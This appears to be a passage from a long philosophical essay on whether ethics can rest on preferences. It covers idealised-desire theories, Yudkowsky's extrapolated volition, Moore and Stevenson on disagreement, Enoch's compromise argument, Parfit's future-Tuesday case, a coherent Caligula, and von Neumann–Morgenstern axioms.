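Loeb (1995) objected that accounts like Brandt's are about what information would *cause* people to want. We trust informed desires because we think the information improves them, but information can also change desires in ways that have nothing to do with insight. If Martin vividly imagined everywhere the banknotes had been, disgust might put him off keeping them, but his disgust would be a poor reason to call keeping them wrong.

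Another difficulty is that a fully informed person may not want what an ignorant one should want. If Martin knew everything, he would not want to look in the wallet for an address, because he would already know it. Peter Railton, who defended a similar account, therefore asked what a fully informed person would want his actual, less informed self to want. An informed Martin would want the actual Martin to look.

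Lewis held that to value a thing is to want to want it. On his theory, a thing is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions, which means having imagined it as fully as possible. To find out whether honesty is a value, Martin must imagine as thoroughly as he can what it is like to live honestly, and then see whether he wants to want it. He can get this wrong, so opinions about value can be false even though value depends on attitudes.

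It also matters who "we" are. Lewis thought that when a speaker calls something a value, he makes several claims at once and waits to see which hold up. He may mean that all mankind would be disposed to value it, or at least most people nowadays, or at least he and his listener, or at least he himself. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats the possibility that people's dispositions don't converge as a recurring problem for theories of this kind. If Ruth would value honesty under Lewis's conditions and the pickpocket wouldn't, the speaker's strongest claim is false, though the weaker ones may still be true.

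### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky went further than Brandt and Lewis by idealising the person as well as the person's information. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a possible goal for a very powerful AI. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B.

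The full proposal concerns what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. If Martin thought faster, he might remember being furious last year when somebody kept his lost phone, and find no relevant difference between the phone and the wallet. If he were more the person he wished he were, he would also be less tempted to keep the wallet. Under all these conditions he would probably return it.

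Yudkowsky knew that extrapolation might not give one answer. He used "spread" to mean that a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable or random, and he wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how much they would agree, a factual question that nobody has answered.

### Would you take the pill?

One test for distinguishing moral preferences from tastes is whether you would take a pill that removed or reversed the preference, perhaps for money. The test circulates on LessWrong and is based on an example of Yudkowsky's. It addresses the concern that the preference view may seem to reduce morality to taste, since it counts both Ruth's liking for vanilla over chocolate and her wish that people return lost wallets as preferences. Ruth would probably accept a small payment to start preferring chocolate, but she would refuse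 a pill that made her stop minding murder.

Michael Smith (1989), in a paper also called *Dispositional Theories of Value*, gives a similar example. He found it annoying when people grinned constantly, but he didn't care whether he went on finding it annoying. He would readily consider getting rid of the dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive.

The difference seems to be what the preferences are about. If Ruth came to prefer chocolate, she would eat chocolate and lose nothing she now cares about. If she stopped minding murder, people would still be murdered, and she would do less to prevent it. Lenman makes a related point about Vito, who sends his mother chocolates. Vito's reason is that they will please her, not that they will satisfy a desire of his, even if he would not send them without that desire. Ruth is likewise thinking about the victims when she refuses the pill.

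But the test doesn't distinguish moral preferences from other ones. Many people would refuse a pill that ended their love of music or their interest in romance. Someone who wanted above all to fill the world with paperclips would refuse a pill that removed that goal, because taking it would lead to fewer paperclips. And people who suffer from excessive guilt might gladly lose some of their scruples.

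Another mark of a taste is that we don't mind if other people don't share it. The philosopher Kirwin observes that if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut-butter-cup, it would be strange to insist that one of them must be wrong. Ruth would not give up her love of music either, but she doesn't think a neighbour who prefers football should change. She does want the neighbour to care about returning wallets. Together, the two marks seem to capture much of what people mean by a moral preference, but they fit a bigot's preferences equally well.

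Smith thought no such difference was enough. Suppose Ruth refuses the pill because she would dislike the person it would make her. If she had grown up caring only about herself, she might equally dislike the person she is now. Each attitude looks arbitrary from the standpoint of the other. Smith compared this to a citizen of Leningrad who disapproves of a Berliner for loving Berlin. He concluded that moral disapproval makes sense only if the person we disapprove of has made some kind of mistake, and that this is possible only if moral concern is a demand of reason.

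His own account therefore includes such demands in the ideal conditions. An act is right if the agent would desire to do it when deliberating by valid principles, such as the principle that relieving someone's pain if one can is desirable, other things being equal. If no such principles are valid, Smith said, then strictly speaking all judgments that an act is right are false, unless people revise what they mean by "right".

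A defender of the preference view can reply that Ruth's disapproval is about the cleaner's lost rent and need not include a belief that Martin has reasoned badly. That seems true of many people's disapproval. But the defender has to accept that a selfish Ruth would be just as sure of the opposite, and that no further standard would make either version of Ruth mistaken.

### Can one adviser understand every life?

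A fully informed person might have to be very strange, not just an ordinary person who knows more. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Each choice will make a person into someone with different loves and hates. An ideal adviser comparing these lives needs to know what each is like for the person living it, and it is unclear whose loves and hates the adviser should use.

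David Sobel pressed a similar objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel argued that full information removes limitations that fundamentally shape people's capacity to value things. Not knowing the arguments against her religion is part of what it is like to be a villager who has never doubted it, so an adviser who knows those arguments can't experience her faith as she does.

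The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering faith is different from having it, and the adviser still needs some character with which to compare the memories. Still, people do make rough comparisons like this. A woman who has recovered from depression can say she is better off now, although she can't feel both conditions at once.

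The objection is therefore serious for theories that rank every life a person could lead, but less so for Martin, who only has to understand how the cleaner's week will go with and without her rent.

### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

Carlsmith's essay examines "idealizing subjectivism", the view that a thing is valuable relative to an agent *because* the agent would have certain attitudes to it after idealisation. On this view, we can't choose an idealisation procedure on the grounds that it leads people to the truth about value, since there is no such truth until we have chosen a procedure. The essay contrasts this with finding an ideal judge of what time it is, where we can look for someone with an accurate clock because the time doesn't depend on the judge.

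An obvious choice is to give the agent all the facts and nothing else, but facts may not settle conflicts between the things he cares about. One of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, believes that it's wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also believes that it's permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and learning more about the two cases won't settle which.

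A being with all the facts might also be too alien to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that are probably not conscious and that serve some purpose the present Carlsmith can't understand. The being insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree after the same enhancement, but that doesn't show whether the enhancement would improve his values or replace them.

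Most theorists therefore add conditions such as calm, empathy or freedom from bias, but these need a defence too. It isn't a fact about the world that people see value more clearly when they are calm than when they are angry, and "bias" normally means a tendency to depart from the truth. Brandt's "normal degree of altruism" has the same problem. If we give the confidence trickster that much altruism, he will probably want to stop stealing, but we have then assumed that he ought to care about other people.

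A defender of the preference view can answer that the agent's own preferences determine the ideal conditions for reflection. Martin trusts what he thinks when he is calm, so calm is ideal for him. But he may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about the wallet. This answer also makes his present preferences about reflection impossible to criticise, although he might well change his mind about a method if it led him to conclude that he should give up something he loved.

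We can't define the ideal method of idealising an agent as the one he would choose if he were idealised, because we would first have to know how to idealise him. His approval of the method afterwards is not enough either. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns its readers into egoists who are glad they read it. An altruist who has not read it could reasonably call it brainwashing, and the readers' gratitude does not show that he is wrong.

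### If reflection has no single end

Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, set out how much might depend on the outcome of reflection. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, considered all six of these possibilities plausible:

1. There are facts about what everyone should prefer, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences.
2. There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind, so most beings have some shared moral values and some values of their own.
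3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection leads to one stable set of preferences, which the person can reasonably call his or her real values.
5. Reflection does not lead to one result. It depends on such things as whether a person drank coffee first, or the order in which he met the arguments.
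6. There are no facts about what anyone should do, even about what is rational.

Yudkowsky replied that his own view was the third or fourth in Wei Dai's terms. Theories that appeal to what people would want on reflection face a problem if the fifth is true. Suppose Martin spends a week with the cleaner and then reads a clever argument that property is a fiction. He may dismiss the argument as an excuse for stealing. If he reads the argument first, he may dismiss his sympathy for her as sentimentality. He has the same information either way, but he returns the wallet only in the first case.

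So the preference view faces a dilemma. Present preferences are at least real, but they seem too crude to be ethics, since they make it right for Martin to keep the cleaner's rent as long as he hasn't thought about her. Idealised preferences look much more like ethics. But if the ideal conditions consist only of facts and logic, they may leave several idealised versions of Martin who disagree. Adding altruism or empathy may produce agreement, but then the theory relies on the moral standards it was meant to explain.

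One response is to tolerate some vagueness. There are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can safely say that doing so would be a mistake for him. If nearly all the idealised Martins would return the wallet, Martin should return it, even if they disagree about much else. This is a good reply for easy cases, but people mostly want guidance on hard ones, where their idealised selves are most likely to disagree.

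A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that a person proceed in small steps, approving each before taking the next. Martin would start by sleeping on the decision and finding out who owns the wallet, before trying anything as drastic as enlarging his brain. This makes him less likely to end up with values he would now find repellent. But the commenter conceded that even simple steps involve value judgments, because different ways of reflecting may favour different sides of a conflicted person.

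Carlsmith concludes that nobody has to obey an idealised self. A friend was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact he must choose how to respond to. So if Martin's idealised selves disagree about the wallet, he must decide which to listen to. Carlsmith thinks such a choice can create a person's values without being arbitrary, but he admits he has no worked-out account of how.

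## Can people disagree about ethics, or be mistaken, if it rests on preferences?

If Ruth and Martin's workmate are each only reporting a preference when they argue about the wallet, it is hard to see how they disagree. In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore built two arguments on this problem against the view that someone who calls an act wrong is merely saying that he has a certain feeling about it, such as disapproval.

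One argument tries to reduce the view to absurdity:

1. If "That was wrong" means "I disapprove of that", it is true whenever the speaker disapproves.
2. If it is true that an act was wrong, then the act was wrong.
3. In the same way, if a speaker approves of an act and calls it right, the act was right.
4. People often have opposite feelings about the same act.
5. So the same act is often both right and wrong.

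Moore thought it evident that no act is both right and wrong. Feelings also change over time, so if they determine what is right, Brutus's killing of Caesar could have been right when his friends approved of it and be wrong now.

Moore's argument goes wrong in its second step. If Ruth truly says "I am hungry", the workmate can't conclude "I am hungry", because "I" refers to him when he says it. On the view that Moore attacked, "wrong" also refers implicitly to the speaker, so when Ruth truly calls an act wrong, the workmate can conclude only that she disapproves of it. Only someone who both approved and disapproved of the act could truly say "It was both right and wrong". Moore's argument does work against the cruder view that an act is wrong, whoever is speaking, if anybody disapproves of it.

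Moore's other, better argument is that if moral claims only reported the speaker's feelings, no two people could ever disagree about whether an act is right. He thought that they plainly do, at least sometimes. When one man says "I like sugar" and another says "I don't like sugar", neither denies what the other said. Saying that people report their society's feelings doesn't help much, because members of different societies still couldn't contradict each other, though members of the same society could. A man can also think an act right while knowing that his society condemns it, so he can't merely be reporting what his society feels.

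Moore's argument concerns only what people mean when they make moral judgments. He allowed that they might make these judgments only because they have certain feelings, and that acts might in fact be right whenever somebody approves of them. The argument also does not apply to some preference views. If "wrong" referred to what everybody would prefer on reflection, Ruth and the workmate would contradict each other, and at least one of them would be mistaken.

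### Opposed attitudes

Charles Stevenson, an American non-cognitivist, answered Moore differently. He distinguished disagreement in belief, where people hold incompatible opinions about the facts, from disagreement in attitude. The encyclopedia article *Emotive Theory of Ethics* gives a simple case of disagreement in attitude, in which A opposes stealing and B does not. The two men talking about sugar don't disagree in this way, since each can take his tea as he likes. Ruth and the workmate have attitudes to the same thing, Martin's returning the wallet, and they can't both get their way.

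Most moral arguments involve both kinds of disagreement. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson thought that attitudes dominate because they determine which facts are relevant, and because the argument ends only when they no longer conflict. Ruth and the workmate may argue about whether the owner is rich, but only because the answer might change how one of them feels about keeping the money. The argument continues if they agree on every fact about the owner but still want different things, and it ends if they both come to want the wallet returned, even if the workmate is only worried about the police.

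According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore conceded in 1942 that Stevenson's account had as good a claim to be true as his own. He later returned to his old view and said he could not imagine what had made him consider leaving it.

Subjectivists can also use this idea, by saying that Ruth and the workmate make compatible statements, as Moore claimed, but report opposing attitudes. This explains why the two argue and why facts about the owner matter to them.

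Opposed attitudes alone don't explain why moral disagreement seems different from other clashes of will. Two sisters may each want to inherit their mother's house without thinking the other is wrong to want it. Ruth, however, thinks the workmate is wrong. Perhaps the difference is that she also disapproves of his attitude and wants everyone else to disapprove of it, but then their disagreement involves more than opposed attitudes to the wallet.

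Ending a disagreement in attitude is also different from finding the right answer. Suppose the workmate hypnotised Ruth into not caring about lost property. They would no longer disagree, but nobody would think he had shown that she was wrong. Stevenson can reply that most of us disapprove of changing people's minds by hypnosis. A realist will say that we disapprove because hypnosis would have the same effect whether or not Ruth was right.

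### Compromise and standing one's ground

David Enoch, a robust realist, thinks that the way people ought to *handle* moral disagreements tells against the preference view. In *How Objectivity Matters*, he called an early version of the argument "partly normative", because it uses a moral premise to reach a conclusion in metaethics. The fuller version is in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011):

1. When two people have to act together and their conflict is due only to their preferences, they should settle it even-handedly, and it is wrong for either to insist on getting their own way.
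2. If morality rests on preferences, a moral conflict is also due only to preferences.
3. So if morality rests on preferences, people should settle their moral conflicts even-handedly.
4. But in many moral conflicts it is permissible to insist.
5. So morality does not rest on preferences.

Enoch illustrates the first premise with two friends who want to spend the afternoon together. One wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. They should toss a coin or take turns, because insisting on tennis would mean treating one friend's wishes as more important than the other's.

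Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, describe a case that Enoch contrasts with this. Two people are planning an experiment on animals. They could use a method that causes serious suffering or a slightly more expensive one that causes none, and one of them thinks animal suffering doesn't matter. The other shouldn't agree to choose the method by tossing a coin. In this respect the conflict is more like a disagreement about how to defuse a bomb. If you rightly believe that cutting the blue wire will set the bomb off, you shouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to cut it.

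Enoch admitted that his principle about compromise has many exceptions, possibly more exceptions than instances. He claimed only that it holds in many conflicts of preference, and that nothing similar holds for conflicts about facts or morals.

In *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, Manne and Sobel argue that the exceptions undermine the argument. If you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. If you want sprouts for dinner and I want you to eat dog food, you needn't mix the two. The friends in Enoch's example ought to compromise because each would rather spend the afternoon together than get their own way, and that can also be true in a moral conflict. If two people must agree on a plan or a child will die, and each thinks the other's plan is morally slightly worse, they should toss a coin.

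What matters, according to Manne and Sobel, is how important it is that a person get their way. They test this by comparing conflicts of preference with moral conflicts about similar things:

| Conflict of preference | Moral conflict | Their verdict on both |
|---|---|---|
| One friend wants tennis, the other a film | Two volunteers disagree about whether it is morally better to help amateur film-makers or to teach tennis to troubled teenagers | Compromise |
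| One friend wants to torture a dog, the other to play tennis | One person thinks that hurting dogs is wrong, the other thinks that it isn't | The person who objects should stand firm |
| Jack wants shrimp in the couple's shared dinners, and Jill finds shrimp disgusting | Jack wants shrimp, and Jill thinks that eating them is wrong | Jill may refuse |

These comparisons are convincing, and they make Enoch's first premise doubtful. But Manne and Sobel count a thing as important if it matters either to a particular person or impersonally, and they accept that a simple subjectivist may have no account of impersonal importance. The dog's pain is important to me, but torturing the dog may be very important to you. If importance depends on preferences, Enoch can say that I am still favouring my own.

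Björnsson and Francén Olinder suggest in response that to think an act right is to think that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. A friend who insists on tennis merely because she wants to play has not made that judgment. The experimenter who objects to hurting animals thinks that she has already taken everyone's wishes into account, including her colleague's, and that the cheaper method is still wrong. If she counted her moral view as one more wish to weigh against his, she would be giving up that view. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think non-cognitivists and relativists can explain why people have such attitudes. If the purpose of moral attitudes is to help people cooperate when their wishes conflict, those attitudes will favour compromise about tennis, but people won't treat the attitudes themselves as more wishes to weigh.

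Another, simpler reply is that Enoch's first premise is itself a moral claim, so on the preference view its truth depends on preferences. Most people want friends to compromise about how to spend an afternoon but don't want anyone to compromise about torturing dogs. The preference view gives them no reason to treat the two cases alike, since it is a view about what makes moral claims true and does not imply that all preferences deserve equal weight.

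### What our concern depends on

Some critics of realism have turned the moral complaint around. Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, objects to non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks and have no effects that we could observe. Parfit held this view, and he said that if there were no such facts, nothing would matter. Hayward argues as follows:

1. A non-naturalist realist must accept that if there are no non-natural moral facts, nothing matters.
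2. Whether there are such facts makes no difference to anything we experience.
3. So the realist must accept that his partner might not matter, even if he is right about all her feelings and everything that has happened between them.
4. To make one's concern for a partner depend on such a thing is to betray her.

Hayward compares Parfit with a baseball fan who seriously believes that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight, and with Ivan Karamazov, who thinks that everything is permitted if God is dead. People often judge each other by the conditions they put on their commitments. A man who would stop comforting his partner if he learned she had deceived him for five years may be reasonable, but one who would stop if she gained weight is a brute, even if she never gains any.

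A realist may answer that moral facts exist necessarily, so there is no possible situation in which his partner doesn't matter. Hayward replies that we also judge people by their attitudes to impossible situations. Unicorns with magical powers couldn't exist, but something is wrong with anyone willing to torture one. A realist could also lose faith in non-natural facts, as many believers have lost faith in God, so he should have some idea what he would do then.

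Realists have a better answer. I believe that if I have no brain, I have no thoughts. But if surgeons opened my skull and found it empty, I would give up my theory about brains rather than conclude that I had no thoughts. Likewise, a realist who came to believe that there are no non-natural facts could decide that he had been wrong about what it takes for people to matter. Hayward considers realists who would switch theories in this way, and asks why they believe in non-natural facts at all if people could matter without them. That is a reasonable question about whether realism has enough evidence in its favour, but it is no longer a charge of betraying a partner.

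A similar charge applies to the preference view. If the cleaner's claim to her £200 depends on what Martin prefers, she would seem to lose that claim if he stopped caring about her. That looks at least as bad as making her claim depend on non-natural facts.

Warenski, in *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, examines how expressivists, who are non-cognitivists, try to avoid two unwelcome implications of simple subjectivism: "If I disapprove of something, it is wrong" and "If I do not disapprove of it, it is not wrong". On their view, when I ask whether kicking dogs would be all right if I stopped minding it, I answer with my present attitudes, which condemn kicking dogs whether or not I mind. Neil Sinclair, whose defence of expressivism Warenski discusses, adds that people use moral judgments to bring their attitudes into line with one another. If I tell you only that I disapprove, I give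 you no reason to share my disapproval, but I may give you one if I tell you that kicking hurts the dog. So a competent speaker treats the dog's pain, not her own disapproval, as what makes the kicking wrong.

People who think moral claims state facts about preferences can make the same move by saying that "wrong" refers to what the speaker disapproves of *now*, even when she is talking about a future in which her attitudes have changed. Ruth can then say that keeping the wallet would still be wrong if everybody came to approve of it. This answers the charge about the cleaner as long as the speaker cares about her, but it doesn't explain how the speaker's own settled attitudes could be mistaken.

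### Agony on Tuesdays

The preference view can easily explain some mistakes, such as wanting something because of a false belief. In *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Kurth discusses a kind of error that the expressivist Allan Gibbard tried to accommodate. For example, I can agree that your plan makes sense given that someone you trust recommended it, but still insist that it is wrong because you chose a bad adviser.

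Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a harder case, a man who makes no mistake of this kind. He is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays but cares about pain on all other days in the ordinary way, so he would book an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a much milder one on Wednesday. He doesn't believe that Tuesdays are special. Parfit thought his indifference irrational, although it fits with everything else the man wants.

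Sharon Street replied in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, by asking what such a mind would be like. Her critic Richard Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that she distinguished two ways of understanding the man.

He may be indifferent only while Tuesday is still in the future. At midnight on Monday his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets booking the operation. So on Monday he has to make sure he can't back out the next day, perhaps by paying the surgeon in advance and asking someone to lock the door. On Tuesday he will try to escape. By Wednesday he will be glad he failed. He now seems less like someone who has made a mistake in reasoning and more like two people who share a body and don't care about each other.

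Or he may still be indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels the sensation but doesn't mind it, and wouldn't take a painkiller if offered one. It is then doubtful whether he is in agony at all, because much of what makes agony terrible is how badly people want it to stop. If he doesn't mind the pain, it is hard to see why he should have chosen on Monday to avoid it.

This reply weakens Parfit's example, because the original description makes it easy to imagine an ordinary man with one silly preference. Everyone we have met who ignored a future pain had failed to imagine it, or hoped that it wouldn't come. We may be assuming the same of Parfit's man, although the example rules it out. Natural selection would also be very unlikely to produce a creature with this indifference, so we have no experience of judging one.

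But the man at war with himself still seems to be making a mistake. He knows on Monday that he himself will be screaming on Tuesday. A defender of the preference view can count his wish on Tuesday for the pain to stop, but still has to explain why that wish matters on Monday. If the defender says the man ought to give it weight anyway, that "ought" no longer depends on what he prefers on Monday. Street was willing to accept that what matters to an agent is contingent on its preferences, even when the agent is very strange.

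### A coherent Caligula

Gibbard gave an example that is harder for the preference view to handle. He imagined a Caligula who aims above all to make other people suffer, and whose preferences are fully coherent and rest on no false beliefs. This Caligula enjoys his victims' suffering because he knows exactly what they feel, and reflection only makes him more confident. Only other people object to what he does, and he already knows they object, whereas the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has a later self who objects.

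Warenski describes a more realistic person of this sort, who has slowly become indifferent to animal suffering. He tortures animals, kills them for fun and sees nothing wrong with bullfighting. He has made no obvious error of fact or logic, and he still holds his principles after reflecting on them. Most of us would say his morals have deteriorated, but he may think they have improved. If a correct principle is just one that survives such reflection, his principles are correct for him.

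On the preference view, whether Caligula acts wrongly depends on whose preferences count. If the speaker's preferences count, "Caligula acts wrongly" is true when nearly anyone else says it. It is also true if the preferences that count are those of a group large enough to include his victims. If only his own preferences count, he does nothing wrong by torturing people. Street accepted a version of this last conclusion about reasons. In her view, an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, because an agent's reasons depend on what that agent values.

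On this view, we can't say that Caligula has overlooked a reason or got something wrong by a standard that applies to him regardless of what he cares about. But we can still call him cruel, lock him up, and say that it would be better if he had never been born. The view doesn't imply that his victims have any reason to put up with him, or that the rest of us should be less determined to stop him.

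People disagree about how much that matters. Realists say the preference view leaves out the most important criticism of him, which is that he is mistaken and would be even if he killed everyone who disagreed. But calling him mistaken wouldn't protect anybody, since he could, like Mackie's villain, admit to doing wrong and not care. The example is therefore evidence against the preference view only for people who are confident that he is making a mistake and isn't just a monster. Many people are, though some of them may be relying on their experience of real tyrants, who have usually been vain and badly informed.

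### "What should I prefer?"

In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, critics of the preference view raised the same problem about a person's own preferences. One complained that equating morality with preference doesn't help you work out what you should prefer, just as equating facts with opinions doesn't help you work out what to believe.

A commenter writing as TimFreeman answered that people have a motive to correct false beliefs, because false beliefs often stop them from getting what they want. He couldn't see any motive for changing a preference, since "obviously one would prefer not to do that". Another participant objected that he had recently changed some of his own preferences. He had taken up scuba diving, which is easier for people who are fit, and now wanted to lose weight and eat differently. TimFreeman replied that this was a change of plan. He argued that the diver's real preference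 was to dive well, since the diver would change his diet again if different foods had different effects.

TimFreeman then asked what his opponents would do if they found an objective basis for saying what they should prefer, and it told them to prefer something else. He expected one of two answers:

- They would carry on as before. Morality would then make no practical difference to them.
- They would follow the standard, at least on days when they had enough willpower. In that case they already wanted to follow it, and what they called "morality" was part of what he called "preference".

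One opponent answered that he would follow morality. TimFreeman used "preference" for everything that drives a person's behaviour except false beliefs, bad planning and purposeless acts such as seizures. Under a definition this broad, anyone who follows a standard has a preference for following it.

But it doesn't follow that the standard depends on that preference. A doctor who changes her diagnosis because of a scan must be disposed to respond to evidence, but the scan would support the same diagnosis even if she weren't. Peterdjones made a similar point when he said that someone could describe all knowledge as belief and ignore the difference between true and false beliefs. TimFreeman replied that experiments can test beliefs, and he asked how anyone could test a preference.

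That is a fair challenge, and a person can often meet it by appealing only to what he already cares about. Martin can find out whose money is in the wallet and check his wish to keep it against his other wants, and what he learns may change that wish. TimFreeman's claim that people have no motive for changing their preferences therefore seems too strong, unless he means only their deepest preferences.

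The question "What should I prefer?" becomes much stranger if Martin sets aside *everything* he cares about, because he then has nothing left with which to judge an answer. Someone could tell him that pleasure is good, and he could ask why he should want what is good.

Some philosophers have nonetheless tried to give an answer that would apply to any mind. Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, argues:

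1. A thing is good if and only if it should please all possible beings who can feel pleasure and judge that their feelings are about something objective.
2. A thing should please someone if and only if being pleased by it would be accurate.
3. Pleasure is accurate for everyone only when it is about pleasure, because an accurate representation resembles what it represents.
4. So a thing is good if and only if it is pleasure.

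Sinhababu compares hope with a picture, which is accurate if it looks like the thing it depicts. Hope is pleasant, so on this account it is accurate when people hope for something pleasant. The comparison is the weak point of his argument, because many accurate representations, such as written weather forecasts, don't resemble what they represent. Even if some feelings are accurate in Sinhababu's sense, Caligula can ask why he should want accurate feelings. This would not trouble Sinhababu, because he doesn't try to ground goodness in reasons for action. But then Caligula could learn from his account what is good, but not what to do about it.

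So whether we need an answer from outside all preferences depends on what we want it for. Martin can decide what to do about the wallet without one, and even if he had one, he would have to care about it before it could guide him. But someone who wants to say that Caligula is mistaken needs such an answer, because all of Caligula's preferences support what he is doing.

### Revising intuitions without a moral reality

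One exchange in the discussion was about the argument "If you approve of women's rights, you should approve of gay rights." TimFreeman supported gay rights because gay people want them, but said he couldn't think of a plausible system of reasoning in which the argument was valid. But people do revise their moral views by asking whether they fit together, and philosophers go further, giving up strong intuitions for the sake of a simple theory such as utilitarianism. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao asks what could justify this if there are no moral facts for the theory to match.

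Zhao takes a realist answer from the philosophy of science. If two students hand in the same essay, they are more likely to have written it together than to have written it separately by chance. Similarly, a single principle may explain why injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong.

Suppose there are *n* kinds of act, each of which might or might not be wrong. If there is a separate duty for each kind, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are *m* features it could be, there are only *m* combinations. With ten kinds of act and twenty possible features, there are 1,024 combinations under separate duties and 20 under a single principle. If we treat all the combinations in each case as equally likely, and one of the twenty features fits our judgments perfectly, those judgments are about 51 times as probable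 given a single principle as given separate duties. Someone who first thought separate duties ten times as likely as a single principle should now think a single principle about five times as likely as separate duties.

If our intuitions are also fallible, a simple theory that conflicts with a few of them may still be more likely to be true than a complicated one. Realists who trust their intuitions more will disagree. W. D. Ross believed in several separate duties, which he thought were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, and he would not have agreed that every combination of duties was equally likely.

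Non-cognitivists can't easily use this argument because it requires degrees of belief in moral claims. A person can disapprove of murder more strongly than of theft, but that seems to reflect how seriously wrong she thinks murder is, not how sure she is that it is wrong. Zhao considers what else might justify a preference for simple moral theories:

- *Convenience.* Most people judge everyday cases without effort. Utilitarianism has a simple principle, but calculating the consequences of every available act is very hard.
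- *Fairness.* Shelly Kagan objects to moral distinctions that nothing deeper explains, such as a slaveholder's distinction between skin colours. But most people are happy to keep the distinction between drowning a man and failing to save him, even if they can't explain it. Every theory has to stop at some distinction, and Kagan's stops at the difference between producing the most good and producing less.
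- *Taste.* Jonathan Bennett said that he wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao thinks it would be self-assertive to condemn other people on the basis of such a wish, and compares it to insisting on a film when everyone else wants to go to the park.

The objection to taste relies on Enoch's principle about compromise, so it is only as strong as the principle. The other two objections don't depend on that principle.

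Carlsmith raises a related worry in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*. He compares anti-realists who talk of seeking the moral truth to people making a map with no territory. If the truth is whatever their inquiry ends with, then an inquiry that ended with maximising bricks would make that the right goal.

Zhao defines realism broadly enough to include non-objectivists, so his argument doesn't directly threaten preference views on which moral claims state facts. If "right" refers to what Martin would prefer on reflection, a moral theory has a fact to match. But that fact is about Martin, and a simple theory will match it only if his reflective preferences are simple. Zhao cites psychological research suggesting that ordinary moral judgment responds to a wide range of features in ways that are very hard to put into rules. Reflection might make people's judgments more regular, but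 nobody knows by how much.

On such a view, Martin has good reason to give up his hostility to outsiders if it conflicts with something he cares about more, but much less reason to give up his special concern for his children merely because a simpler theory would exclude it.

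## What does decision theory mean by an agent's preferences?

So far we have used the phrase "what Martin prefers" without defining it. Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose when they are unsure what will happen, offers an exact definition of preference and a way to measure preferences with numbers. If these work, people who ground ethics in preferences can say precisely what ethics rests on.

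In decision theory, an agent's preferences are a ranking of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferring one option to another roughly means considering it more desirable or more worth choosing. "X ≿ Y" means the agent considers X at least as desirable as Y. If X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, the agent strictly prefers X (X ≻ Y). If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X, the agent is indifferent between them (X ~ Y).

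Decision theorists call a risky option a "lottery" if the agent knows the probability of each outcome, or is willing to act as if it did. They write "pX + (1 − p)Z" for a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise gives Z. For example, 0.6X + 0.4Z is a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theory of such preferences in 1944. In a common version, it has four axioms:

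| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some p strictly between 0 and 1 |
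| Independence | Mixing the same third option into X and Y doesn't change which the agent prefers | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p above 0 |

Continuity conflicts with some moral views. Suppose a woman thinks that no amount of money could justify even a tiny chance of killing an innocent person. She would like to be £10 richer, but she finds no gamble between gaining £10 and killing someone as good as leaving things as they are, so her preferences break the axiom. But many ordinary acts, such as driving to work, carry some small chance of killing someone, so she will find it hard to live by these preferences.

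Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, adds an axiom that people often forget. It requires an agent to care only about the overall probability of each outcome, not about how that probability arises. Winning £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row must be exactly as good as winning £5,000 by drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight balls. This rules out liking or disliking gambling for its own sake.

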